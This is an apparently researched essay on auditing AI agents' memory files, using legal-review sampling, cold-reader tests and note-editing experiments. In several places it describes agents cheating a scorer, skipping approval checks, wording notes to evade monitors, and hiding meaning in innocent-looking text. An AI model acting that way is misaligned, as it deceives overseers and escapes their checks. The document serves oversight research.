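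Under the order, the defendants would train the software in seven rounds, then read a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had rejected. They also agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents they used for training, including those they had labelled irrelevant, except any that were legally privileged. The plaintiffs still objected, but a more senior judge upheld the procedure.

Acceptance then spread. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck treated it as settled law that a party could use the method if it wished, and in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) he refused to force an unwilling party to use it. The English High Court approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016). A 2018 order in an American case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a stricter check, in which an expert relabels a mixture of accepted and rejected documents without knowing how anyone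 had labelled them before. The result therefore reflects the reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's.

Lawyers are now trying language models on large reviews, as Keeling, Mangum and colleagues discuss in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. A language model can work from a written description of what is relevant, so it may need few or no labelled examples. It might also recognize from context that "wire warp" meant a trap correction, which would avoid much of the trouble that Blair and Maron found.

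But it may be hard to tell how good such a reviewer is. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two more people labeled the results for every question in a standard test of search systems. They often disagreed with the official labels, although the ranking of the systems stayed about the same. When the researchers scored these people as if they were search systems, the test could not distinguish them from the best systems. If a language model disagrees with human reviewers no more than they disagree with one another, ordinary human labels can't show whether the model or the reviewers are right.

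### Sampling the discarded pile

Sampling the rejected documents, as in *Da Silva Moore*, is called an elusion test. The test estimates how many relevant documents the search missed, and it works the same way whether a keyword search, a classifier or a language model rejected the documents.

Suppose that a search has set aside a million documents as irrelevant. A lawyer draws 3,000 of them at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance that a single draw misses is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the clean sample, she sets that chance to 5 per cent:

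```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001
```

This gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent, so as many as 1,000 relevant documents may remain among the million. When a sample contains no relevant documents, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

Whether missing up to 1,000 relevant documents is a good result depends on how many the search found. If it found 9,000, recall is at least 90 per cent. If it found 100, recall could be as low as 9 per cent. Both searches would sound excellent if a lawyer reported only that 99.9 per cent of the discarded documents were irrelevant.

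The test is very weak when the number of relevant documents is small:

| Relevant documents left in the million | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing a single remaining document, the lawyer would need to read 950,000 of the million.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises a relevant document when she sees one. The teams in the Verizon study picked out only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had called relevant. If she also recognises only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2,000. Her attention may also slip because almost everything in the pile is irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack cite research showing that people who search images miss far more targets when the targets are rare.

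### What carries over to agent memory

A company that monitors its agents could adopt much of this. The most useful lesson is to measure recall instead of judging a search only by what it finds. Suppose the firm with the invoicing agent wants to know whether the agent ever sends bills without approval, and a monitor flags 40 sessions from the past year. If 35 of them are real problems, the monitor has high precision, but the firm doesn't yet know its recall. To estimate that, it would have to read a random sample of the sessions the monitor didn't flag.

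Companies can also test a monitor on records for which they already know the answers. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, describe simulated trials of this kind for methods that aim to find all, or nearly all, relevant documents. Investigators have already sorted the contents of OpenAI's message board, so it could serve as such a test for monitors of agents. The test collection would need to be realistically large. Blair and Maron point out that earlier experiments had made full-text search look good because they used fewer than 750 documents.

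It also helps to settle the procedure before anyone sees the results. *E-Discovery Protocols for Predictive Coding*, a talk by the consultant William Webber for the Victorian Society for Computers and the Law, presented a procedure that runs from the initial request to a certified result. It uses sampling for internal quality control and to let outsiders verify the outcome. A company could similarly write down in advance what its monitor should look for, how many rejected sessions a person will read, and what that person has to find there for the search to count as a failure. Otherwise, the company will be tempted to stop as soon as the results look reassuring.

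A memory file as short as the invoicing agent's needs none of this, because someone can simply read all of it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts ask for a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the dispute. The assisted reviews of the Enron emails count as a success even though they missed almost a quarter of the relevant documents on average. Lawyers can usually tolerate such misses because many documents repeat the same facts, so they can make their case with the documents they have.

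One note in an agent's memory may matter more than all the rest. If it tells the agent to skip approval for certain customers, finding 99 other notes about approval doesn't make up for missing it. An elusion test offers little help, since a sample of 3,000 from a million notes has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including that note. The firm would do better to sample the agent's actions, because a note that affects many invoices gives the firm many chances to notice that something is wrong. The firm doesn't get those extra chances if the agent will act on the note only once.

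Lawyers also know roughly what they are looking for. A request for documents may be vague, but someone has written it down, and in the Enron test the teams could ask a senior lawyer what it meant. An overseer can't write such a request for misbehaviour she hasn't thought of. Random samples help here because they don't depend on a search term or description. As Blair and Maron note, people are much better at recognising important information than at recalling it, so someone who reads random sessions may notice a problem she would never have thought to search for. For that to work, her instructions must let her report anything odd, not just tick a box for each known problem.

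The elusion test also assumes that nobody wrote the documents to evade it. The Enron employee who announced by email that he would be shredding was evidently not trying to hide it. But in Blair and Maron's case, the people who might be blamed for the accident described it in vaguer terms, which was enough to defeat the lawyers' searches. A capable agent that knew how its overseer searched could go further and choose words that the monitor would not flag. Random sampling would still pick up some of its notes, but a reviewer might mistake them for routine ones. If the reviewer would recognise only one in a hundred bad notes, finding none in a random sample of 3,000 from a million notes would be consistent with about 100,000 bad ones.

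Finally, the opponent in a lawsuit has a reason to doubt the search. They may have their own copies of some emails and can complain to a judge if those emails are missing. Such challenges do find mistakes. Roitblat and colleagues report that in the 2008 TREC test, the competing teams appealed 966 of the reviewers' 13,339 decisions, and the senior lawyers sided with the teams about 80 per cent of the time.

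A company that searches its own agents' memories usually has nobody to contest the result, and its staff may be relieved to find nothing. OpenAI let outside investigators in only after another company had made an attack public. A company could create some opposition by giving a second team the records the first team rejected and rewarding it for each missed problem it finds.

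## Notes whose meaning depends on their writer

An overseer who finds the right note may still not know what the agent meant by it, even if every word is English. The agent may abbreviate, refer to a situation that nobody recorded, or use a familiar word in a new sense. Some text also affects a model in ways that its ordinary meaning doesn't explain.

### Two reading exercises

The invoicing agent's memory file contains four lines:

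```
Acme: net 45, not 30
Export fails over 500 rows, split
Skip step 4 for the usual ones
Approval: see Tuesday
```

The Acme and export lines are merely abbreviated, and a stranger can work them out.

A reader of the note "Skip step 4 for the usual ones" can look up step 4 in the firm's numbered procedure, as long as nobody has inserted a step since the agent wrote the note. But no file lists the usual ones. They could be customers who order every month, customers whose bills never change, or three customers the bookkeeper happened to name that day. If step 4 is the approval check, each reading lets a different set of bills go out unapproved.

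The note "Approval: see Tuesday" could mean that the bookkeeper gave or refused her approval on Tuesday, or that she promised to decide by then. The agent may have meant an email, a transcript or a conversation, and the program may since have deleted the transcript.

The agent that opens the file next month will start with an empty context window, so it won't know what happened on Tuesday either. If the bookkeeper remembers Tuesday, she knows what the note meant when the agent wrote it, but she still doesn't know how the agent will interpret it then. That interpretation will determine which bills go out.

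Before it posted anything, the OpenAI agent that started the message board considered writing "anyone found softtrace?" in its chain of thought, which OpenAI has published. A stranger can see that this is a request, but "softtrace" could be a file, a program or a fault. The note that the agent posted, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", makes clear who wants what and how to help. "Softtrace" was probably the protein database file that the agent needed, though OpenAI's technical report doesn't confirm it. The agent may have written the posted version more clearly because it was addressing strangers.

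### How people write for colleagues and for themselves

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran into the same problem when he tried to learn from a psychiatric clinic's files how it chose which patients to treat. He and Egon Bittner explain in a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) that staff wrote for colleagues who already knew the patients, the clinic and one another, so a brief remark was enough. An outsider had to know how the clinic worked to interpret the files, so they were little help in finding that out.

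Garfinkel thought the staff had good reasons to write this way. Fuller records would have taken time away from patients, and nobody could predict which details a researcher might later want. If anyone challenged the clinic, the files also had to help show that staff had treated patients properly. None of this required the files to be clear to a stranger.

People leave out even more when they write for themselves. Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Information Scraps*, studied the sticky notes, scribbled lists and self-addressed emails that office workers keep outside their official systems. These workers often wrote just enough to jog their own memory. Language models learn from human writing, so an agent may pick up this clipped style without the memory that lets people understand such notes later.

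*Reexamining Organizational Memory* (Ackerman and Halverson, 2000) describes a company's telephone hotline, whose staff relied partly on records that other people had made. According to the paper, information is usually stored without its original context, so a later reader has to reconstruct enough of that context to use it. The hotline staff could often do this because they knew the company. Someone inspecting an AI agent's notes may not know enough about the agent's work to tell what "see Tuesday" refers to.

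Someone with the right background could understand these notes, however obscure they are. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a language that only its speaker could understand, even in principle, because its words referred to sensations that only the speaker could know. He imagined a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain sensation returns. He argued that the diarist could not tell whether they were using the sign correctly or only thought they were.

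An agent's notes are not private in this sense. "The usual ones" referred to particular customers. The bookkeeper may know who they were, and anyone with access to the agent can run it and see which customers it picks. An overseer puzzled by a note therefore lacks evidence. She may be able to get it, though sometimes only with great effort, and sometimes the record she needs no longer exists.

### Familiar words in new senses

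A familiar word used in a new sense is more likely than an abbreviation to mislead a reader, because she can see that the abbreviation needs decoding but may not notice that she has misunderstood the word.

Wijk and colleagues had trouble understanding the messages that OpenAI's agents wrote to one another. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. Another agent reasoned that it should "respect JAN hold". "JAN" was short for JAN183411, an agent that had asked the others to wait, and not for January.

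The agents also gave new meanings to "poisoned" and "causal". They called an agent poisoned if it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they believed the scorer would notice this and disqualify it. They called a scorer causal if it checked how an agent had found its answer. AI researchers usually call a model poisoned when someone has corrupted its training data, so a security analyst who read about poisoned agents might start by mistakenly looking for corrupted training data.

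Wijk and colleagues worked out these meanings because they had tens of thousands of messages and could compare them with the agents' reasoning. Someone with a single memory file would have far fewer examples of how an agent used a word.

### Reasoning text after reinforcement learning

Researchers have also found reasoning text that hardly anyone can follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, call a model's move away from ordinary human usage "language drift". A mild example is the style of Anthropic's Claude models, which users have nicknamed "Claudish". It includes sentences like "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge changes into the code. In a severe case, evaluators found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Meanings can also shift, as when a small model that Sullivan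 and Koller trained on school mathematics confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Part of their explanation is that the reward doesn't favour ordinary English. In the training they study, a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its reasoning affects the reward only by changing the answer. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, makes the reasoning resemble those examples.

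To make this precise, they measure drift roughly as follows and average the result over many prompts:

```
drift = sum over all texts of P(text) × ln( P(text) / M(text) )
```

Drift measures how far the probabilities a model gives to texts are from their probabilities in human language. Each text includes both the reasoning and the final answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding a model only for its answers permits unlimited drift, while supervised training allows only a finite amount. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

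They conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without hurting performance, but the proof is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people answer a question with one of two plain English texts, and 80 per cent choose the right one. A model that uses the same texts but gives the wrong one only once in a thousand tries has a drift of about 0.88. If it errs once in a million tries, its drift is about 2.26. The measure rises because the model makes fewer mistakes than people do, even though its language hasn't changed.

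Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift could lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that if a model kept writing the same wrong reasoning as people and then gave the right answer, the words of that reasoning must have changed meaning. But a model could also reason correctly, in plain English, about a problem that most people get wrong. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how much drift a useful level of performance requires.

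More worryingly, their experiments found that reinforcement learning produced more drift than supervised training on tasks the original model couldn't already do, which are the tasks companies most want new models to learn. Separate training runs also drifted in different directions, even when they began with the same model and data. If a company replaces its agent's model, the new model might therefore have trouble interpreting some of the old one's notes.

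It is still unclear how much the strange text helps models reason. Sullivan and Koller point out that when DeepSeek penalised one of its models for mixing English and Chinese, the reasoning became more readable but performance fell. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports mixed evidence from 14 models. Accuracy dropped by 53 per cent when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning, but across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility and accuracy were unrelated. In some small models, nonsense words appear between coherent steps and seem to contribute nothing. They may remain because the model had no incentive to remove them.

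Agents can work for a long time without their language drifting. *SCARCE* (2026) examined the private reasoning of agents that negotiated with one another over repeated runs, and found that their phrasing barely changed. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50 to 12 per cent. But these measures compare words and short sequences of words, so they would miss a familiar word used in a new sense. Stable language can also depend heavily on context. One agent wrote "my 220 stands as declared", which is good English but means little to someone who doesn't know that 220 was its price.

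Companies' own reports also suggest that legible text can be hard to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects disclosures from three of them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without writing one. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor but still described its reasoning as legible.

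Davies and Bearman propose scoring how easily a person can follow the reasoning. In the July version of the paper, Davies and Oliver Guest instead wanted companies to report what proportion of the reasoning was in human language. The new measure would also suit memory files better, since a note like "Approval: see Tuesday" is entirely in English but can still be hard for a reader to follow.

### Words that affect models unexpectedly

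Sometimes a word has an effect that a person wouldn't predict even if she knew the whole situation. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, describes an example from an early experiment:

1. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and froze its weights.
2. They added one new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of very terse, one-sentence answers.
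3. They asked the model for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack".
4. They put "lack" into an ordinary request, asking for a tiramisu recipe and then for "a lack answer".

When the researchers asked for a "lack" answer, the model replied with a recipe that read, in part, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." They had assumed the word was a mistake, but asking for a single-sentence answer instead produced a less terse reply. Hewitt calls words like this "machine-only synonyms". The effect partly carried over to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that had never been given the new word.

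If an agent's memory file contained the line "give lack answers", a person would probably take it for a typing error. A person could also misunderstand a sentence that makes perfect sense, such as the one that made a model copy a fake grading script in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment. But in Hewitt's case the researchers created the new word themselves, which doesn't show that agents fill their notes with such terms. Models can also explain themselves more helpfully. Gemma said that another new word, which the researchers had trained on incorrect answers, stood for "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

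Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told one model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before, though nothing in the numbers would suggest owls to a person. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

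The model acquired the preference when it was trained on the number lists, but not when Cloud and colleagues put the lists in its context window instead. An agent that only reads its notes also has them in its context window, so the study gives little reason to fear that ordinary-looking notes will change its preferences. A company that later trained a model on those notes would have more reason to worry.

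A model could also deliberately hide a meaning in innocent-looking text, and someone who took the text at face value would miss it.

### How much a reader can recover from a store

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, tested how much a reader could learn about a user from an agent's memory store. They invented 50 users and gave each of them 31 hidden characteristics, covering skills, knowledge, past experiences, personality and the kind of help they liked. The test worked like this:

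1. A model played the user and asked an agent for help with 31 tasks. Each task gave the user a natural chance to reveal one characteristic without asking about it directly.
2. The agent stored what it learned using one of four memory systems, or had no memory at all.
3. A model read the store and tried to reconstruct each characteristic.
4. Another model judged the attempt on a scale from 0 to 1.

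For each system, the model tried once with the whole store and once with only the five items the system's search returned. The fourth system's store was too large for the model's context window, so the table leaves it out.

| What the system kept | Score with whole store | Score with five items |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, word for word | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Linked notes written by a model | 0.611 | 0.540 |
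| Facts extracted and merged | 0.613 | 0.473 |

The word-for-word record was hardly more useful than the condensed notes, so most of the failures can't be due to details the agent dropped when it wrote the notes. In these three systems, at least 93 per cent of the characteristics were either recovered from the whole store or, according to a model that read the conversation, revealed by the user. Often the evidence was there, but the reader couldn't combine it.

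This result calls for some caution because the users were simulated and models did all the reading and judging. When people checked 30 of the cases attributed to the memory, they agreed in only 22 that the user had revealed enough.

How users liked to receive help was easiest to recover, with scores of about 0.76 to 0.77 from the whole store. One-off experiences scored only 0.42 to 0.45. Ma and colleagues think these scores were lower because the reader had to know both what happened and what it led to, and a store could preserve the event without its connection to the result. The line about Tuesday has the same weakness.

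The agents' task results didn't reveal these gaps. The agents completed more than 99.8 per cent of the tasks with every system, including the one with no memory. A firm could therefore be happy with its agent even if an outside reader had to guess at what its memory file meant. *MEMAUDIT* doesn't show whether the agent would have interpreted its own store any better, so it measures how informative a store is rather than shared meaning.

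### Whether writing for a fresh instance makes notes clearer

An agent in a new session can't remember what it meant by an earlier note, unlike an office worker rereading a sticky note. Defenders of text memory can argue that this forces agents to write self-contained notes, because a note that nobody else could understand would be useless to the agent too. Companies encourage such notes. Anthropic, for example, warns the model in its default compaction prompt that it may lose the conversation history.

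This is a good reason to expect fewer notes like "see Tuesday" as agents improve, but a much weaker reason to expect notes in language that people understand. The fresh instance has the same weights as the writer, and therefore the same associations and habits of abbreviation, so it may understand a phrase that baffles the bookkeeper.

Writing notes for the model rather than for people can also save money, since shorter notes leave more room in the context window. Sullivan and Koller describe a method by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that compresses text into a form people can't read but models can still use with little loss. It relies only on prompting, so a company could adopt it without retraining a model.

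A fresh instance may also guess at what a note leaves out. Suppose every instance takes "the usual ones" to mean customers who order monthly. The invoices will go out on time and the agent will behave consistently, so nobody will have an obvious reason to rewrite the note, even if the bookkeeper meant something else.

Agents have slightly more reason to use common language when a different model will read their notes. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets one model extract memories that another may use, and any company may switch to a newer model. But Gemini's response to "lack" suggests that two models can share a usage that puzzles people. Models trained separately can also come to use words differently, so a second model might understand more or less of a note than a person would.

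### A cold-reader test

A company could find out by giving the notes to readers who weren't involved in the work. For the invoicing agent, the test might go as follows:

1. The firm picks a random sample of notes, along with every note that could affect a payment.
2. It gives them to a person who knows bookkeeping but not this firm, to a model from another company, and to several fresh instances of the agent's own model. All of them also get the rest of the memory file and the instruction file.
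3. Each reader applies the note to the same set of cases. For "the usual ones", they look through the records of 20 customers and mark those for whom they would skip step 4. They may also answer that they can't tell.
4. The firm compares their choices with one another and with the raw record of what the agent learned, if it still exists.

The readers apply the note rather than explain it because a paraphrase can hide a disagreement. Two readers might both write "skip step 4 for regular customers" and then skip it for different customers.

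The pattern of correct answers would help the firm see what is wrong with a note:

| Person | Another model | Same model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | The note is clear, at least for these cases |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | The models share a usage that people don't |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | The note depends on this model's own habits |
| Wrong | Wrong | Instances disagree | The note refers to something nobody recorded |

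As in the Verizon review, a high agreement rate could be misleading, because most of the 20 customers probably aren't usual ones. The firm should look at which customers each reader chose to skip. If no raw record survives, agreement shows only that the readers made the same guess.

Existing scoring methods cover part of this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a scale from 0 to 4 for how well a person can follow a model's reasoning, and a separate score for whether any necessary reasoning is missing. But the grader must assume that the person monitoring the model also gave it the task. An inspector who opens a memory file six months later may know nothing about the task. She may also find a note easy to follow and still misunderstand it, as the investigators did with PHASEONE, so the firm needs test cases as well as a score.

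For words like "lack", the test needs another step. A model asked what the word means might simply give the dictionary definition, even though the word makes its answers shorter. Hewitt and his colleagues check a model's explanation of a new word by putting the explanation into the prompt in place of the word. The firm could do the same with the person's paraphrase of a note and see whether the agent still handles the test cases in the same way. (Whether the agent acts on the original note at all is a separate question.)

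When a note fails, the firm can have the agent rewrite it, for example as "Skip step 4 (approval) for Acme and Birch, agreed with the bookkeeper on 3 March 2026". The new line takes up more of the context window, but a stranger can follow it. The firm should still check it with the bookkeeper, because an instance that wasn't there on Tuesday may have stated a guess as if it were a precise fact.

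## Testing whether stored text drives behaviour by editing it

A reader can understand an agent's note without knowing whether the agent acts on it. A tester can find out by changing the note, running the agent again and comparing its behaviour. In tests on several kinds of agent, some depended heavily on their notes, while others did about as well after researchers replaced the notes with strings of symbols.

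### Forking a run and changing one note

Suppose that the firm with the invoicing agent wants to know whether the line "Acme: net 45, not 30" is the reason Acme gets 45 days to pay. The bookkeeper could delete the line and look at next month's invoice. But next month's agent will also see new orders and emails, and may run on a newer model, so she couldn't tell what had caused a change. It is better to start both versions from the same saved state:

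1. Just before the agent reads its memory file, the firm saves everything the agent can use, including the conversation, the files and a test version of the accounts.
2. It makes a second copy of this state and edits one note in it, leaving everything else alone.
3. It runs the agent many times from each copy, with no way of sending anything to customers.
4. It counts how often the agent takes a particular action, such as giving Acme 45 days.

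The difference between the two rates is the effect of the note:

```
effect = P(action | note as found) − P(action | note edited)
```

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". An effect of 1 means the agent always takes the action with the original note and never with the edited one. An effect of 0 means the edit makes no difference to how often the agent takes the action.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this method to agents that search for documents. For each of the ten documents returned at every search step, the researchers delete that document alone and replay the run from that step, using the log to keep everything earlier the same. They find that a document's usefulness on its own does not predict how much it contributes to the agent's search. If the same is true of notes, an overseer can't tell which notes matter by how important they look.

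The firm can edit the Acme note in several ways:

| Edit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Delete | No line about Acme |
| Blank | "Acme:" |
| Corrupt | "Acme: net #5, n@t 30" |
| Swap | "Birch: wants paper bills" |
| Reverse the meaning | "Acme: net 30, not 45" |
| Change the value | "Acme: net 60, not 30" |
| Harmless control | "Acme: 45 days, not 30" |

These edits test different things. After a deletion, the agent may look up the terms elsewhere, whereas a blank entry might prompt it to ask. A swapped note keeps the usual style and length but has the wrong content. A reversed note shows whether the agent follows the content even when it is wrong. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this test to an agent's reasoning, replacing one step with a step that contradicts it and letting the agent continue. For the Acme note, "net 60" gives the clearest result, because the agent has no other reason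 to choose 60 days.

The control edit rewords the note without changing its meaning. If this edit changes the invoice terms about as often as the edit to "net 60" does, the changes probably come from the unfamiliar wording or from chance, and the firm shouldn't attribute them to the number of days.

### How many runs are enough

Models choose words with some randomness, so two runs from the same state can differ even without an edit. Suppose the firm runs the agent 20 times with each version of the Acme note. All 20 invoices give 45 days with the original note, and all 20 give 60 days with "net 60". The estimated effect is 1 − 0 = 1. This result is decisive because, if the edit made no difference, the invoices would split this neatly between the two versions only about once in 138 billion times.

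The firm then tests the more worrying note, "Skip step 4 for the usual ones", by deleting it. The agent skips the approval check in 12 of 20 runs with the note and 11 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gives:

```
1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.31
```

The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.36. The note might make the agent skip approval far more often, or less often, or not affect it at all. To get the margin down to 0.05, the firm would need about 750 runs of each version. (It has also learned something more urgent, which is that the agent often skips approval without the note.)

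All 20 runs about Acme start from the same month's orders, so they show the note's effect only in that situation. The firm would learn more from a few runs in each of several months. If its program always picks the model's most likely next token, repeated runs from one state will be nearly identical, and the firm would learn little more from 20 than from one.

Testing many notes also produces false positives. If a file contains 100 notes that do nothing, and the firm counts an effect as real whenever the 95 per cent margin excludes zero, about five of the notes will seem to matter. The firm should check any surprising result with fresh runs.

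### Raw records and condensed notes

The broadest set of such tests comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. By "faithful" they mean causal dependence, and the study doesn't measure completeness. They tested 13 models in nine environments, which covered factual questions, mathematics, websites and household chores in a text-based simulation. The agents used four memory systems, none of which changes the model's weights:

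| System | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| ExpeL | General lessons, plus records of similar tasks that went well |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Notes that it updates after each task, plus similar past problems and answers |
| ReasoningBank | Short lessons only |
| G-Memory | Lessons and records that several agents share |

The researchers edited raw records by emptying them, shuffling their steps or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied or corrupted condensed notes, filled them with symbols, or replaced them with irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." Then they measured how often the agents completed their tasks.

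Agents depended much more on the raw records than on the condensed notes. For example, a team of agents using G-Memory and a large Qwen3 model completed 78.4 per cent of 134 household tasks. When the researchers replaced the example records with unrelated ones, the rate fell to 47.8 per cent. When they replaced the condensed notes with symbols, the team completed 77.6 per cent, one task fewer than with the original notes. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the records the agents had made themselves cut success from 75.4 to 47 per cent. But emptying the Qwen3 team's own records lowered its success rate by only 6.8 percentage points.

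The notes may have had little effect because the agent also had the raw records. ReasoningBank supplies no raw records, so the researchers could use it to check this. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks. But corrupting the lessons, replacing them with irrelevant remarks or filling them with symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text, or its style, may account for some of the benefit.

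Editing ExpeL's condensed notes changed the behaviour of larger models about as little as that of smaller ones, across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The larger models completed more tasks, and they should also write more useful notes, since in ExpeL each model writes its own.

Individual comparisons in the study are less certain than the overall pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered factual questions, it scored 53 per cent with intact notes and between 47 and 56 per cent with edited ones. With 100 questions per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 14 points if the samples are independent. Using the same questions in each condition can narrow that margin, but a modest effect could still go undetected. The contrast between records and notes is stronger evidence because it appeared with many models and in all the systems that supply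 both.

### Why agents might ignore condensed notes

Zhao and colleagues give three causes. The first is that many notes are too vague to be useful. One lesson was to look up an exact name when search results were ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. A raw record shows which search the agent ran, what came back and what it did next, so the agent can copy those steps.

The second is a bias in how the model processes its input. The researchers estimated how sensitive the model's output was to each part of the prompt by calculating how much it would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. The condensed notes consistently had little influence, the raw records had a moderate amount, and the current task had the most, especially in the later layers. The estimate is approximate and covers only Qwen3 models, but it agrees with the editing experiments.

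Finally, an agent may already know enough to do the task without its memory. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, editing a Qwen3 model's raw records or its notes made little difference to its accuracy. With intact memory, it answered 62 per cent of the first set and 48 per cent of the second correctly. Across seven different edits, it scored 63 to 65 per cent on the first set and 43 to 47 per cent on the second.

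The researchers' own examples show that agents sometimes follow condensed notes instead of ignoring them. The examples are tasks that an agent completed without the notes but failed with them. In one, a customer asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent with notes recalled advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and reported $2,126.32 without opening them. The agent without notes opened an order and reported $365.42, which the grader accepted. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the agent with notes cited the advice in its reasoning and followed it.

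Notes can influence an agent's results without changing its success rate. If they make ten tasks succeed and ten others fail, the rate stays the same even though 20 results changed. Notes can also change how an agent completes a task without affecting whether it succeeds. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a paper on robots, therefore treats a changed action, a correct choice and a successful task as separate outcomes. The invoicing firm would need to do the same. If deleting a note makes the agent stop asking for approval, a test that only checks whether the invoice went out will miss the change.

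### Agents that learned to use their notes

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) later found much stronger dependence on notes. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, they used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to keep memory files during four kinds of long task: making a series of purchases, repairing software, researching questions and building machine-learning models. Whenever the program was about to clear the context window, the agent had to record the state of the task in a file, and it could also keep other notes. Almost all of the reward came from progress on the tasks rather than the notes themselves.

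After training, the researchers tested the agent on new tasks. They forked each run at its first context reset into three versions, with the memory files intact, blank, or filled with notes of similar length from a different task of the same kind. All three versions had the same model, task state, other files and number of actions left.

Blanking the notes reduced the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them reduced it by 11.5. Both edits lowered the success rate in all four kinds of task. The largest drop, 29.4 points, came from blanking notes in the shopping tasks. Swapping caused its largest drop, 16.7 points, in the research tasks.

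The swap is a more convincing test than filling a file with symbols, because the agent sees normal-looking notes about the same kind of work. It also shows that the agent's benefit doesn't come only from having a memory file. But the researchers changed all the saved notes at once, so they can't tell which ones mattered.

### What may reconcile the results

One obvious difference is that Zhao and colleagues used models as their makers had supplied them, while Luo and colleagues trained theirs. That training could reinforce both writing a helpful note and acting on it, because either could lead to a reward later. A version that didn't learn directly from its memory actions succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 54.4 per cent for the full version. So training on memory use improved performance, but the researchers didn't blank an untrained agent's notes for comparison.

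Another difference is whether the agent could get the information anywhere else. After a context reset, the notes may be the only record of what the agent has done and why. In the shopping tasks, later purchases depend on earlier decisions and customer requirements, and the program clears the record of each session. In a software repair, the agent can still inspect the partly repaired code on disk. That would help explain why blank notes did the most harm in shopping, though Luo and colleagues didn't test this separately.

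The notes also differed in content. Zhao and colleagues mostly edited general lessons from other tasks, whereas Luo and colleagues removed information about the task in progress. An agent can work out for itself that it should check an ambiguous name, but not that a customer has already bought a blue coat or that Acme has 45 days to pay.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) gives evidence that facts of this kind matter even to an untrained agent. Its method, Causal Memory Intervention, tests each note to select which ones to give a model. The model answers a question with no memory, with one note, and with an altered version of that note, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1. The questions were about long conversations between other people, so the model could rarely answer them from general knowledge.

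| Type of note | Average effect on score |
|---|---|
| Useful | +0.307 |
| Irrelevant | −0.009 |
| Harmful | −0.033 |

On 87 questions, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time with no memory, 21.8 per cent with the full conversation history, and 81.6 per cent with the notes the method chose. A few short notes were therefore much more useful than the raw record, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues' work would suggest. But few real memory files are as well prepared as these notes. GPT-5 had rewritten the evidence for each right answer as a clear, self-contained note, and the method used labels that marked harmful notes.

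The model may have used the harmful notes even though they had little effect on its score. It did badly without any memory, so a note that replaced one wrong answer with another would hardly lower the score. Altering the useful notes lowered the score by only 0.027 on average, but the model may have relied on parts of the notes that survived the alteration, such as a name or a date.

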